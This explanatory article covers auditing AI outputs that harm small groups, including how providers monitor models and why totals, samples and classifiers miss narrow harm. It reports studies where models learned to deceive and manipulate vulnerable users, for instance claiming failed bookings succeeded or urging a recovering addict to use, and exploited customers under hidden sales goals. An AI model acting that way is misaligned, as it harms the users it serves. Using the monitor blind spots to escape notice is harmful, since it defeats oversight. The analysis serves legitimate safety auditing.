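# Auditing AI outputs that reach only a few people

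## How AI providers monitor what their models say

Auditing AI outputs that reach only a few people means finding out what an AI system writes to small groups, and whether it harms them, when most available measurements describe the system's output as a whole. The systems are mostly large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. A language model composes a new answer to every request, and the answer can depend on who is asking, the earlier conversation and instructions from a business that the user can't see. Often only the recipient reads it. A chatbot can give a false statement to forty people and a correct one to everybody else, whereas a newspaper prints a false statement for all its readers, including those who know better.

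The companies that run these models do check them, and how much they can check depends on the path a request takes.

### One request, there and back

Suppose a housing association with nine thousand homes adds an assistant to its tenants' app. The association pays a *provider*, the company that runs an AI model and can see the model's traffic, rather than training its own model. This makes the association an *operator*, a business or person who builds a product on a provider's model and sets the model's instructions. Its software reaches the model through the *model API*, the interface that carries an operator's requests to the provider.

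A tenant types that the boiler has stopped working, asks who pays for the repair, and gets an answer a few seconds later. The tenant doesn't see the *system prompt*, the standing instructions for the model, into which the association has pasted its repair rules. The association's software joins the system prompt to the tenant's message, may add a line from its own records about the building and the lease, and sends everything to the API. At this point, nobody in the chain knows more than the association, which has the tenant's name and address, wrote the system prompt, and can keep every answer.

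The provider receives the bundle as text, under the association's account. It can run software over the system prompt, the question and the answer, but it usually cannot tell who the tenant is. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends, but does not require, that operators attach a "safety identifier" to each request, a scrambled code that stands for one end user. Without these codes, the provider cannot distinguish the association's nine thousand tenants from a single customer. It also does not learn whether the tenant went on to pay a plumber.

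Some operators buy the model through a cloud company. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, Amazon processes the data when an operator uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, and Google processes it when an operator uses the version Google manages, so each company's own storage rules apply.

When someone uses ChatGPT or Claude directly, the provider runs both the product and the model, so it knows which account is involved and receives users' complaints.

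### The checks and the traffic they cover

Automatic classifiers have the widest reach. A classifier is a program that reads an exchange and scores it for one kind of problem, such as malware or sexual content. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes running several at once during a conversation. Each is a Claude model prompted or trained to spot one type of violation. When one flags an exchange, Anthropic can add instructions to the system prompt to steer the answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the model from answering. Since the release of GPT-5, OpenAI has sorted API requests by risk level. If an operator's requests repeatedly score as high-risk, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If those requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the operator's access to the model.

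Classifiers work on the exchange as it happens, so they can cover traffic that the provider never stores. But developers typically train them on a specific set of harms, which makes unanticipated harms hard to surface, according to Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, an account of Anthropic's own monitoring. Classifiers also miss some of the harms they are trained to detect. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) compared Anthropic's classifiers with a second model's judgement of how worrying each conversation was. In one group, "unconstrained" role-play, the classifiers had flagged 31% of the conversations. This figure suggests a gap but does not measure it exactly, because the second model's judgement could be wrong and some of the conversations may not have broken a rule.

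Human review mostly starts after a classifier flags a conversation. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that trained staff consider the flagged ChatGPT conversation, its surrounding context and the user's behaviour over time, then dismiss the case, escalate it or ban the user. Few people read unflagged conversations. Sumers and colleagues give two reasons for not reading them: doing so raises privacy concerns, and there are far too many.

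Providers draw random samples, but in limited ways. Tamkin and colleagues randomly sampled a million conversations from the Free and Pro versions of Claude.ai and analyzed them with software rather than having people read them. Anthropic's reviewers read a random sample of prompts when they investigate a user, but only after a summary of that user's activity has looked suspicious. Under one of its newer storage arrangements, OpenAI may keep a sample of requests for automated safety review. None of these involves a person reading conversations drawn at random from all of a provider's traffic.

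A usage dashboard shows staff overall patterns of use without the individual conversations. Anthropic's version, Clio, groups conversations by topic and shows analysts the groups. When the Clio paper appeared in 2024, the tool's coverage depended on the purpose of the run. Runs for research, the kind whose results Anthropic publishes, excluded Team and Enterprise customers and everyone on the API, so they would miss the housing association and all its tenants. Runs for safety investigations covered a subset of the traffic on Anthropic's own API, and authorised staff could trace the results back to accounts. These runs still excluded some customers, including trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements. Anthropic also watches for unusual spikes in an account's activity. For some risky uses, it has a model summarise everything an account has done, so that a reviewer can spot misuse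 such as a click farm, where each click looks harmless on its own.

Who receives a user's report depends on who owns the product. A ChatGPT user can complain to OpenAI, while a tenant using a housing association's chatbot complains to the association. In *To Implement AI Responsibly, Third-Party Deployments Must Require Safeguards* (2024), the Center for American Progress examined this arrangement using My AI, the chatbot Snapchat had built on OpenAI's technology. Reports about My AI went to Snapchat, and OpenAI did not require operators to forward the reports they received. The think tank pointed out that an operator breaking the provider's rules has no incentive to pass such reports on. OpenAI now advises operators to give users an easy way to report problems and to have a human monitor it, but the complaints still go to the operator.

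Account bans are the usual end of the process. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* lists 11.4 million banned accounts in the first half of 2026. Users filed 398,000 appeals and won 42,000. The total includes bans for breaking several sets of terms, including the rules on which countries Anthropic serves, so it doesn't show how many conversations were harmful. A ban also punishes something the customer did. On the API, that customer is the operator, unless the operator sends an identifier for each user. If an organisation using OpenAI's models with special cybersecurity rules has not sent these identifiers, OpenAI may suspend the entire organisation.

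### What providers keep

A classifier can check an exchange without storing it. Nearly every other check needs a stored record, but some customers have a *zero data retention* agreement, under which the provider does not store their requests and outputs. The table gives the API terms in late 2026, from OpenAI's documentation, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* and Google's *Additional usage policies* for the Gemini API. Google has different terms for models on its cloud platform.

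| Route | Ordinary terms | Zero retention or exemption |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Requests and outputs in abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days | Content left out of the logs, with OpenAI's approval |
| Anthropic API | Requests and outputs deleted within 30 days; flagged content kept for up to 2 years | Content not stored once the answer has gone back, except for legal reasons or to combat misuse |
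| Google's Gemini API | Requests, context and outputs kept for 55 days | Content and identifying details removed before logging |
| Google Cloud, most Google models | Requests logged only after a classifier finds suspicious activity, then kept for up to 90 days | Customers with a Master Agreement exempt by default |

According to Anthropic's developer documentation, conversation content "is not retained by default" except with its most capable models, but the terms in the table allow Anthropic to keep it for up to 30 days. Either way, Anthropic keeps an ordinary, unflagged API exchange for no more than 30 days.

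Some monitoring continues under zero retention. Anthropic still keeps the classifiers' results, though not the text they classified. OpenAI keeps images that a scan flags as possible child sexual abuse material so that staff can review them. But the providers can't go back and read the text later. OpenAI makes the operators it approves responsible for making sure their users follow its policies.

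Both companies changed their arrangements in 2026, because some attacks can be detected only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets through. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required logs to be kept for 30 days for its most capable models, the Mythos class and its Fable versions, even for customers with zero-retention agreements. By default no employee can read the stored logs, and staff can get access only through a controlled route, for example after an automated flag. Anthropic is already making exceptions, including a new scheme that lets business customers keep the logs in their own cloud storage and choose fully automated review. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*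 reports that eligible customers get zero retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 while they wait for the scheme.

It is harder to tell who holds the logs when customers use these models through Google. Google logs all traffic to the Mythos and Fable models for up to 30 days. Anthropic says the stored data stays in Google's cloud, but Google tells customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that they must agree to share the data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring.

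OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) introduced Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns across a customer's related requests while the text stays in storage that the customer controls. OpenAI's staff see the category and severity of an alert but none of the content. If the company needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, it can still withdraw zero data retention from a customer for specific models, with written notice. Its staff may then read the content that classifiers flag.

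The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that zero data retention never applied to personal ChatGPT plans. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, users on personal Claude plans choose when to delete their chats, and the company then removes them from its systems within 30 days. A provider can therefore see more of what its model writes in the provider's own consumer app than in a business's product.

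Providers cannot monitor models that people download and run themselves. Meta, for example, has published the weights of its Llama models, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. Meta never receives the requests, so it cannot run classifiers on them, log them or ban an account. Only whoever runs the copy can monitor it, and they may choose not to. Even when a cloud company hosts such a model, prompts may not be logged. Google leaves prompt logging off by default for the open models it hosts.

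### Forty tenants

The housing association in the earlier example has ordinary terms with its provider. One of its buildings has forty flats on an older lease. Tenants there used to pay for boiler repairs, and the system prompt still says they do. The association took over the cost two years ago and updated its website but not the system prompt. Over one winter, all forty tenants ask the assistant about a broken boiler, and it politely and clearly tells each of them that they must pay for the repair. Tenants in the association's other 8,960 homes get the right answer. Some of the forty pay a few hundred pounds, while others can't afford the repair and use an electric heater instead.

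An answer about who pays for a boiler contains no threats, malware or sexual content, so the provider's classifiers don't flag it and no reviewer opens the conversations. A random sample of the provider's traffic would most likely contain none of the forty, and a reader who saw one would find that the answer agreed with the system prompt. If the association's account is on a dashboard, the forty conversations are in a large group about household repairs. The tenants have little reason to complain about what looks like their landlord's policy, and those who do will complain to the landlord. Nobody has misused the model, so there is no account to ban. By the end of spring, the provider has deleted its copies of all forty conversations.

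## What counts as a narrowly targeted output

The forty tenants got a wrong answer because of the building they live in, while the association's other tenants got the right one. The wrong answer is a *narrowly targeted output*, which is an output that meets three conditions:

1. It depends on who receives it or on which product they use.
2. The audience is small compared with the whole user base.
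3. People outside that audience do not get the same output.

The definition requires neither intent nor harm, although the word "targeted" suggests intent. The association misled its forty tenants by oversight, and its output still counts. When a florist's chatbot tells a few dozen customers about this week's delivery slots, its messages meet all three conditions but don't need auditing.

A language model rarely words two answers alike, so two answers count as "the same output" here if they share the feature that an auditor worries about. In the boiler example, that feature is the claim that the tenant pays. Let *p* be the share of answers with the feature when a member of the group asks, and *q* the share when anybody else asks the same thing. For the boiler, *p* is 1 and *q* is 0. The gap is smaller in most real cases, so the third condition is often a matter of degree.

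The second condition has no natural threshold. Size matters because a small enough group barely changes an average, and how small the group must be depends on which average someone is monitoring. Forty homes are 0.4% of the association's stock and a far smaller share of the provider's traffic.

### What the definition leaves out

A language model generates text partly at random, so it sometimes gives a wrong answer to a question it usually answers correctly. If one boiler answer in two hundred were wrong regardless of who asked, about forty-five of the nine thousand households would get a bad answer, slightly more than the forty in the example. But *p* would equal *q*, the forty-five households would have nothing in common, and most of them could fix the problem by asking again, which would not help the forty tenants.

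A disparity between large groups fails the second condition. If a model suggested lower salaries to women than to men, *p* and *q* would differ, but the affected group would be about half the population. An analyst who split the averages by sex would see the gap.

Personalisation that affects everyone is harder to distinguish from narrow targeting, because each person gets a different answer. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. The flattery was about each user's own ideas, but it was widespread, so *p* and *q* were both high. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, and by Sunday its staff could see that something was wrong, although their pre-launch tests had generally looked good. If the same flattery had gone to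 one user in a thousand, the weekend's feedback would probably have looked normal.

A mass campaign, such as a network of bots that gives millions of voters the wrong polling date, reaches too many people to count as narrowly targeted, even if it words the message differently for each voter.

### Learned in training

Narrowly targeted outputs have at least four origins. A model can learn them in training, an operator can set them up, a provider or one of its employees can set them up, or the model's memory of a user can produce them. Researchers have studied those learned in training most closely.

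Providers have an obvious reason to train on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, since users supply them for free. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used simulated users to test what a model learns from such ratings when harmful answers please some users. The assistant was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. In most settings, another copy of the same model took the user's perspective and scored each answer from 1 to 10. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations.

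The researchers trained the assistant in rounds. In each round, it held a batch of conversations, and they treated the best-rated sixteenth as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization to make answers like the first group more likely and answers like the second less likely. This algorithm can learn from single good or bad examples, whereas many methods need two competing answers to the same question. The adjusted model held the next batch of conversations, and the rounds continued until the ratings stopped rising.

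| Setting | The simulated user | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Confides a problem such as drinking, gambling or violence, and wants approval for it | Encourage the behaviour |
| Booking assistance | Wants a flight, hotel, table or ticket, and cannot see that the booking tool has failed | Claim that the booking worked, ignore the error, or talk the user out of booking |
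| Action advice | Wonders whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users go ahead |
| Political questions | Asks a question that reveals a political leaning | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, even though it often directly contradicted the model's safety training. In these first runs every user rewarded it, so the model gained no extra reward by limiting it to particular users.

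The researchers then made therapy talk more realistic. Most users now gave good ratings to sound advice, but a minority were "gameable", meaning that they could be led to give good ratings to harmful answers. The model also saw a short profile of each user, presented as notes from earlier sessions. Gameable users' profiles implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other profiles described people who made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while still giving the rest appropriate advice. It learned to treat the two groups differently because doing so earned the highest total rating. Encouraging everybody would have displeased most users, and giving everybody sound advice would have displeased the gameable ones.

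In one example, from a run with 10% gameable users, a restaurant owner who has been off methamphetamine for three days is exhausted and afraid of losing his job. When his profile described him as overly dependent on the chatbot, the model told him to take a small hit to get through the week. The researchers then changed only that description, to describe him as open to other ways of managing stress. The model now praised his three days off the drug and challenged his belief that he needed it.

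A model can learn to target gameable users even when their profiles don't call them gullible. In a follow-up in which half the users were gameable, Williams and colleagues removed the gullible label from the profiles and gave gameable users a fondness for red and the others a fondness for blue. The model learned to exploit the users who liked red, and did so faster than it had learned to exploit users described as gullible. The researchers suspect that the word "gullible" had made the model more careful. In another version, the opening situations were identical for both kinds of user, so the model could tell them apart only from the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others. An auditor who tests only the obvious vulnerable groups could therefore miss the group that a model has learned to exploit.

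### Why the safeguards made it subtler

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix ordinary safety examples into every round of training. Even when these made up to three-quarters of the data, they did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations. They did improve the model's scores on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), which made the model look safer. Without any remedy, the model trained with 2% gameable users had scored the same on these tests as the original model.

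The second remedy was an AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, which read the conversations and removed harmful ones before the model learned from them. The researchers tried a plain instruction, a set of written principles, a five-point scale with a strict cut-off, and a version that turned the rejected conversations into examples of what not to do. These often reduced the harm, but none was clearly best. In booking assistance, the judge stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model began raising doubts about whether the user should book at all.

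One would expect this from the training method. The judge removes the manipulation it detects, but the ratings still favour any other way of keeping a failed booking from annoying the user, so the model learns whatever the judge misses. The researchers had even told the judge that users couldn't see the booking errors. In therapy talk, by contrast, the judge caught most of the blatant encouragement, but the borderline conversations it let through were enough to teach the model to be consistently harmful.

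### What simulated users cannot show

The simulation cannot show how many real people reward harmful advice. The researchers chose the 2% figure and tested it only in therapy conversations. Their simulated users were also unusually easy to learn from, because every conversation got a score and every gameable profile contained a clue. Many real users never rate anything, and someone who likes a reckless answer may regret it days later. Williams and colleagues concede that some settings are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that consistently fails. The simulation still seems good enough to show that targeting can emerge in plausible conditions, which was their aim. They ran no trial with real users, which would have been expensive and hard to justify ethically.

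Some evidence from real products suggests that user ratings can push a model towards pleasing people, but it doesn't show a model singling out a few users. The GPT-4o update included a new training signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI thinks this probably added to the model's flattery. That model pleased people in general. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes fifteen versions of a social chatbot, eight of them released to the public, tuned partly with data from user traffic. For the twelfth version, a program trained to predict preferences favoured the new answers 70.7% of the time on user traffic, but the depth of users' engagement fell by 2.9% because the developers had trained the model too hard on an imperfect guess about what users like. These figures average over users, so they don't show whether any version treated a few of them differently.

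*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) adapted three of the four settings, leaving out booking, and trained eleven models of different sizes. Its main measure was how much more harmfully a model treated gameable users than other users, which is close to *p* minus *q*. In therapy talk, larger models exploited gameable users less, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between model size and this difference. (A rank correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no link.) The correlation was +0.81 in action advice and +0.72 in political questions, so larger models were worse in those settings.

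To find out why, the researchers made action advice more like therapy talk, one step at a time. Telling the model that it was a therapy chatbot was enough to remove the link between model size and exploitation. The results came close to those for therapy talk only when the researchers also stated each user's vulnerability explicitly and removed differences in writing style. Larger models seem to become more careful when the instructions say that someone is vulnerable, but better at exploiting people when the only clue is an approval-seeking tone. This is a problem for ordinary chatbots, which are seldom told that a user is vulnerable.

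Half the users were gameable in all of these runs, so Eshuijs and colleagues did not retest the 2% result. Their training method might also make that result harder to reproduce, because it compares several answers to the same message and so mostly strengthens what the model already tends to write. The earlier method picked the ten best-rated conversations out of 160. If 2% of users were gameable, about three of the 160 conversations would be theirs, and if they gave the highest ratings, those conversations would fill three of the ten places.

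Damage may also spread beyond the users who caused it. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) simulated therapy conversations in which 10% of users had harmful leanings, then trained the assistant on the best-rated conversations. Its deception rate on a general test rose from 26.9% to 30.5%. But the rate also rose to 27.9% after training with no such users, and to 28.8% when they made up 20% of users, so the evidence for spreading is weak at these levels. If the effect is real, it would help auditors, because a general test can catch a fault that has spread to everyone.

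### Set by an operator

An operator can produce a narrowly targeted output with one sentence in a system prompt, either by accident, as the housing association did, or for money. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, gave fifteen models hidden sales goals in 540 invented customer-service scenarios. In one, an airline customer who is very short of money asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without a sales goal, one model recommended the refund all twenty times. After the researchers told it to promote the voucher, it cited the customer's tight finances as a reason to take the voucher.

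The researchers built every scenario this way. They asked a model which of two options it preferred, kept the scenario only if the preference was stable, and made the other option the operator's goal. They also wrote each customer's message in two versions that differed by one sentence, so that money was either extremely tight or not an issue. This let them separate ordinary selling from selling that exploits a weakness. If *e* is the share of replies that use the customer's stated situation as a lever, the effect they measured is:

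(*e* with the goal − *e* without it, for vulnerable customers) − (the same difference for the matched customers)

Across the nine open models, a plainly stated goal raised the share of replies that pushed the operator's option from 13.9% to 54.1%. Replies used the customer's situation as leverage 10.4 percentage points more often when the customer had money trouble, and 6.7 points more often when the customer was in distress. Customers who said they knew little about the subject were slightly less likely to get such a reply than those who knew more.

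The operator's sentence in these runs named a product to sell but did not mention poor or anxious customers. The model inferred whose troubles would help the sale. The operator supplied the motive and the model's training supplied the targeting, so a targeted output can come from both. Training can also prevent this targeting. GPT-6.1-sol promoted the operator's option in at most 2.1% of replies, and GPT-5.4-mini followed the goal fairly often but used money trouble less against customers who had it than against those who didn't.

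Jiang and colleagues studied single replies to invented customers and did not measure whether anyone would have taken the advice. Their results don't show how many businesses write such prompts, but they do show that an outsider may struggle to prove that a business has written one. When the instructions also told the model to hide its goal, two human readers tried to tell the pushes it was instructed to make from those it made on its own. They were right 56% and 66% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

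### Set by a provider or an insider

A provider controls the model, its default instructions and which accounts get which version, so it could single out a group without an operator's help. OpenAI, for example, routinely tries new models on a small number of users first, and during the GPT-4o episode it changed ChatGPT's system prompt to reduce the flattery. An employee with the same access could make similar changes for a worse reason. Nobody seems to have documented a provider or an insider doing this to harm a small group, so for now the only evidence for this origin is that the controls make it possible.

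The closest public case has an unknown cause. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes the security company's tests of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The testers gave R1 fifty programming tasks and varied only the system prompt, which named the client the code was for, such as a financial institution based in Tibet or an organisation run by the Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. They used 121 versions of the prompt and sent each combination of task and prompt five times, for 30,250 requests in all. Another model scored the code for security flaws, and its scores matched a human reviewer's about 91% of the time on a sample of 85 answers.

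R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of its answers when the prompt named no client, and in 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is 43%. Each variation produced 250 answers, so the difference is about twenty vulnerable answers. The Tibetan control system also seems to be the most striking result among 121 variations, and the top result in a long list is usually partly luck. Lawfare, a national security publication, pointed out that the report has no figure for control systems elsewhere, so part of the increase may have nothing to do with Tibet. Still, CrowdStrike found statistically significant increases for several variations that mentioned Tibet, Uyghurs or the Falun Gong, which chance in one comparison wouldn't explain.

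R1 meets the first condition, since its code depended on the client, and the second, since few developers write software for these groups. It meets the third only in part, because R1 gives everyone some insecure code and only the excess is specific to these groups. The contrast was sharper in a follow-up test. When CrowdStrike asked for a Uyghur community website, R1 built a working site that never checked whether visitors had logged in, so anyone could open the administrator's page. The same kind of request for a football fan club produced milder flaws. R1 also refused 45% of the requests for the Falun Gong. A developer notices a refusal at once and can use another model, but a missing login check may stay in place until somebody abuses it and harms the site's members, who never used R1.

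The testers ran the model without DeepSeek's app or API, so the cause must lie in the model. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code for these groups. It guesses that training R1 to follow the Communist Party's line gave the groups' names negative associations, which then made R1 perform worse on unrelated tasks. Deliberate sabotage and an accident of training could produce the same code, so no one can tell from the code alone which it was.

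### Produced by memory of the user

Many assistants save notes about a person and add them to later conversations, which can produce outputs that only that person sees. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) tests this in two steps. First, an assistant accepts a user's claim and saves it as a note. Then, in a later chat, the assistant relies on the note without access to the original conversation. In trials with one model, correcting the note worked better than correcting the assistant in conversation.

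*Recalling Too Well* (2026) compared the use of notes from past conversations with the use of full transcripts, across three memory systems and five models. In the conversations, the user had expressed a misconception. The models went along with it more often when they worked from notes, and much of the increase came from the step that extracts notes from the conversation. One proposed fix is to include the assistant's side of the conversation, which suggests that the notes had included the user's mistake but not the assistant's reply to it. According to *PersistBench* (2026), the risky notes record strong beliefs, preferences tied to the user's identity, or claims of expertise, which a model may defer to even when the expert is plainly wrong.

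*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that memory profiles were associated with more agreement in some models but not in Llama 4 Scout, possibly because it wrote the profiles poorly. OpenAI has seen memory make flattery worse in some cases, but has no evidence that it does so broadly.

Whether an output counts as narrowly targeted depends on how it is described. Suppose an assistant tells a man that his tablets are safe with alcohol because he believed so last month. That answer reaches only him, but the general behavior, deferring to whatever the user believed last month, may affect everyone with memory switched on, and an average over those users would reveal it. The specific description is better for an audit because it includes the claim that could hurt him.

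### Three hard cases

Suppose a fraudster builds a fake bank helpdesk on a provider's model, and forty pensioners talk to it. The bot would give anyone the same script, so the output doesn't depend on who the pensioners are. It still counts as narrowly targeted because it depends on the product, which only those forty people use. If the fraudster runs five thousand copies under different accounts and two hundred thousand people get the same script, it is a mass campaign, even though each account reaches only a few people. The audience of an output has to include everyone who gets it, across all accounts.

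Flattery that goes only to people with delusions also counts. It differs from the GPT-4o update, which flattered everyone and may have hurt such people most. The first condition is hard to apply here. A man who believes that his neighbours control his thoughts will write messages that other people don't write, so it is unclear whether the model is responding to him or to his words. A paired test sends two requests that differ only in who seems to be asking. The researchers could do this with the restaurant owner by changing the profile and keeping the question, but this man's belief is part of his question, so removing it would change the question. It seems best to count the case anyway, since hardly anyone outside the group would send the message or get the reply.

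The last case is a standard satay recipe that makes one reader ill because she is allergic to peanuts. Everyone who asks gets the same recipe, so it fails the first and third conditions. It still fails them if she told the assistant about her allergy last week. In that case, the assistant should have taken her allergy into account, which is a serious fault but needs a different check.

As with narrowly targeted outputs, though, the recipe's text alone may look harmless. When Williams and colleagues removed the word "gullible" from their profiles, the AI model that scored harm stopped counting encouragement to overeat or overspend as harmful, because it no longer had that information about the person being encouraged. They estimate that even a model that behaved as badly as possible would then have scored only about 85% for harm.

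## Why broad monitoring misses harm to a few people

A *broad monitor* is any check that works on totals, random samples or scores of single outputs across the whole user base. Most of the checks that providers describe are of this kind. The argument that they miss harm to small groups goes like this:

1. Broad monitors act on totals, random samples or scores of single outputs.
2. Harm to a small audience barely changes a total.
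3. It seldom turns up in a random sample.
4. A narrowly targeted output can look harmless to anyone who doesn't know the recipient, so it can also get a good score.
5. Therefore a broad monitor can show nothing unusual while every member of a small group is badly hurt.

The claims about totals and samples are arithmetic, but the claims about how monitors work and what targeted outputs look like are factual and need evidence. The conclusion is only that broad monitoring can miss harm to a few people, so how often it does also needs evidence.

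The claim about how monitors work is mostly true. Anthropic's account summaries and OpenAI's search for patterns across a customer's requests do combine many exchanges, but they are meant to find customers who misuse the model, and the forty tenants had done nothing wrong. Other checks read much less at a time. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes the 21 AI evaluators that check products at MagicSchool, whose AI tools millions of teachers use. Many of these evaluators read one output and ignore the user's message and the earlier conversation, because the team did not want to overload the evaluating model with text.

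### How a small group disappears from a total

If nobody outside the audience suffers the harm, then:

overall harm rate = audience's share of traffic × harm rate within the audience

Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users who each hold ten conversations a week, for a total of 100 million. In one week, 200 of these users each have one harmful conversation. These 200 users hold 2,000 conversations, or 20 in every million, and one in ten of their conversations is harmful. Across all users, the harm rate is 2 per million conversations.

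This rate cannot exceed the audience's share of traffic. If all ten of each person's conversations were harmful, it would be 20 per million. The formula also has no term for severity, so a conversation that costs someone their savings counts the same as one that wastes an afternoon.

A provider usually counts a category of harm rather than one exact fault, so the other cases in the category hide the new ones. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude models to rate 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. They found severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in 0.076% of them, for example because Claude had confirmed a delusion or made something up. At that rate, the chatbot in the example would have 76,000 such conversations a week, and 200 more would raise the total by about 0.3%. Even if the provider counted every case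 correctly and the cases were independent, chance alone would typically move the weekly count by about 276 in either direction (the square root of 76,000), so an extra 200 would not stand out.

Counting people instead of conversations makes small groups slightly easier to see. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. In the example, counting harmed users raises the rate from 2 to 20 per million, which is still tiny.

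Splitting the total by topic can help much more. Sharma and colleagues also looked for conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, or to take over their moral judgements or personal decisions. The rate was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle but below 1% in software development, which accounted for about 40% of use. An overall average would have hidden much of this difference. This problem is called *hidden stratification*. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a medical imaging model that has high overall accuracy but consistently misses a rare, aggressive cancer.

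But an analyst has to know which attribute to split the traffic by. Topic is an obvious choice, and a program can work it out from the conversation. Few analysts would think to split a housing association's traffic by the age of the lease.

Random sampling would also miss nearly all of the harmful conversations. A sample of 10,000 would have about a 2% chance of including even one of the 200, and a sample as large as Sharma and colleagues' would include about three.

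### Outputs that look harmless

Those three conversations would help only if a reader recognised the harm. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tested how much recognising harm depends on knowing the user. They asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro questions about health and money that anyone might ask. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote profiles of imaginary clients, some secure and others with several problems at once, such as debt, illness and isolation. OpenAI's o3 model then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, both with and without seeing a client's profile.

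The judge scored the answers about 5 ("safe") when it had no profile, and the same answers about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when it had the profile of a highly vulnerable client. The chatbots had no information about the clients, so none of the answers was narrowly targeted. The experiment shows how much a reader can miss when the log contains only the question and the answer.

The researchers did not formally check the judge's ratings against human ones, and a judge that has just read about someone's debts and illness might rate any advice lower. But scores for the least vulnerable clients stayed level or rose a little, so the profiles didn't lower every rating. The direction of the effect seems more trustworthy than its size.

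Reading the whole conversation may not tell a reviewer enough about the person in it, even if the user supplies some of the missing facts. In a second experiment, Kempermann and colleagues added up to five facts about the client to each question. They tried the facts that chatbot users said they were most likely to mention, and those that professionals considered most relevant to safety. Neither set of facts fully closed the gap between the two kinds of rating.

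OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a similar problem within ChatGPT, where a conversation may appear benign if the model can't see warning signs from an earlier one. The company now gives the model short, temporary notes about such signs. In internal tests spanning several conversations, the changes improved the rate of safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. The notes cover only these dangers, and they work only if the user has said something revealing. Nothing in the forty tenants' chats showed that the boiler answer was out of date.

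There is fair evidence that some harmful outputs look harmless, but it doesn't show how many narrowly targeted outputs do. If a chatbot tells a recovering addict to take a small hit, any reader would find that alarming, and a good classifier should catch it.

### Classifiers read everything

Classifiers can read all of a provider's traffic, so they can detect harmful conversations that a sample might miss. They could in principle flag one conversation in a hundred million, but they would also flag too many others.

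Suppose a classifier detects 90% of the harmful conversations in the example and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It would find 180 of the 200 harmful conversations but also raise about 100,000 false alarms. At three minutes per flag, the provider would need about 125 full-time reviewers, each of whom would find one or two real cases a week. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The disease in its comparison affects one person in 10,000, which makes it fifty times more common than the harmful conversations in this example.

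*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting violent re-arrest, works out the general limit. Let *s* be the share of harmful conversations that the classifier flags, *q* the share of harmless ones that it flags, and *π* the share of all conversations that are harmful. Then:

odds that a flag is correct = (*s* / *q*) × *π* / (1 − *π*)

Here *s*/*q* is 900 and *π* is 2 per million, so the odds that a flag is correct are about 1 to 556. For half the flags to be correct, *s*/*q* would have to be about 500,000, which at 90% detection means fewer than two false alarms per million harmless conversations.

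False alarms also inflate estimates of *prevalence*, the share of conversations that break a rule. If the provider used this classifier, it would estimate about 1,002 per million when the true figure was 2. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows that for rare violations, the relative error is roughly the false-alarm rate divided by the true prevalence. That ratio is 500 here, so catching more of the real cases would hardly improve the estimate. If all 200 harmful conversations stopped, the measured rate would fall by less than 0.2%.

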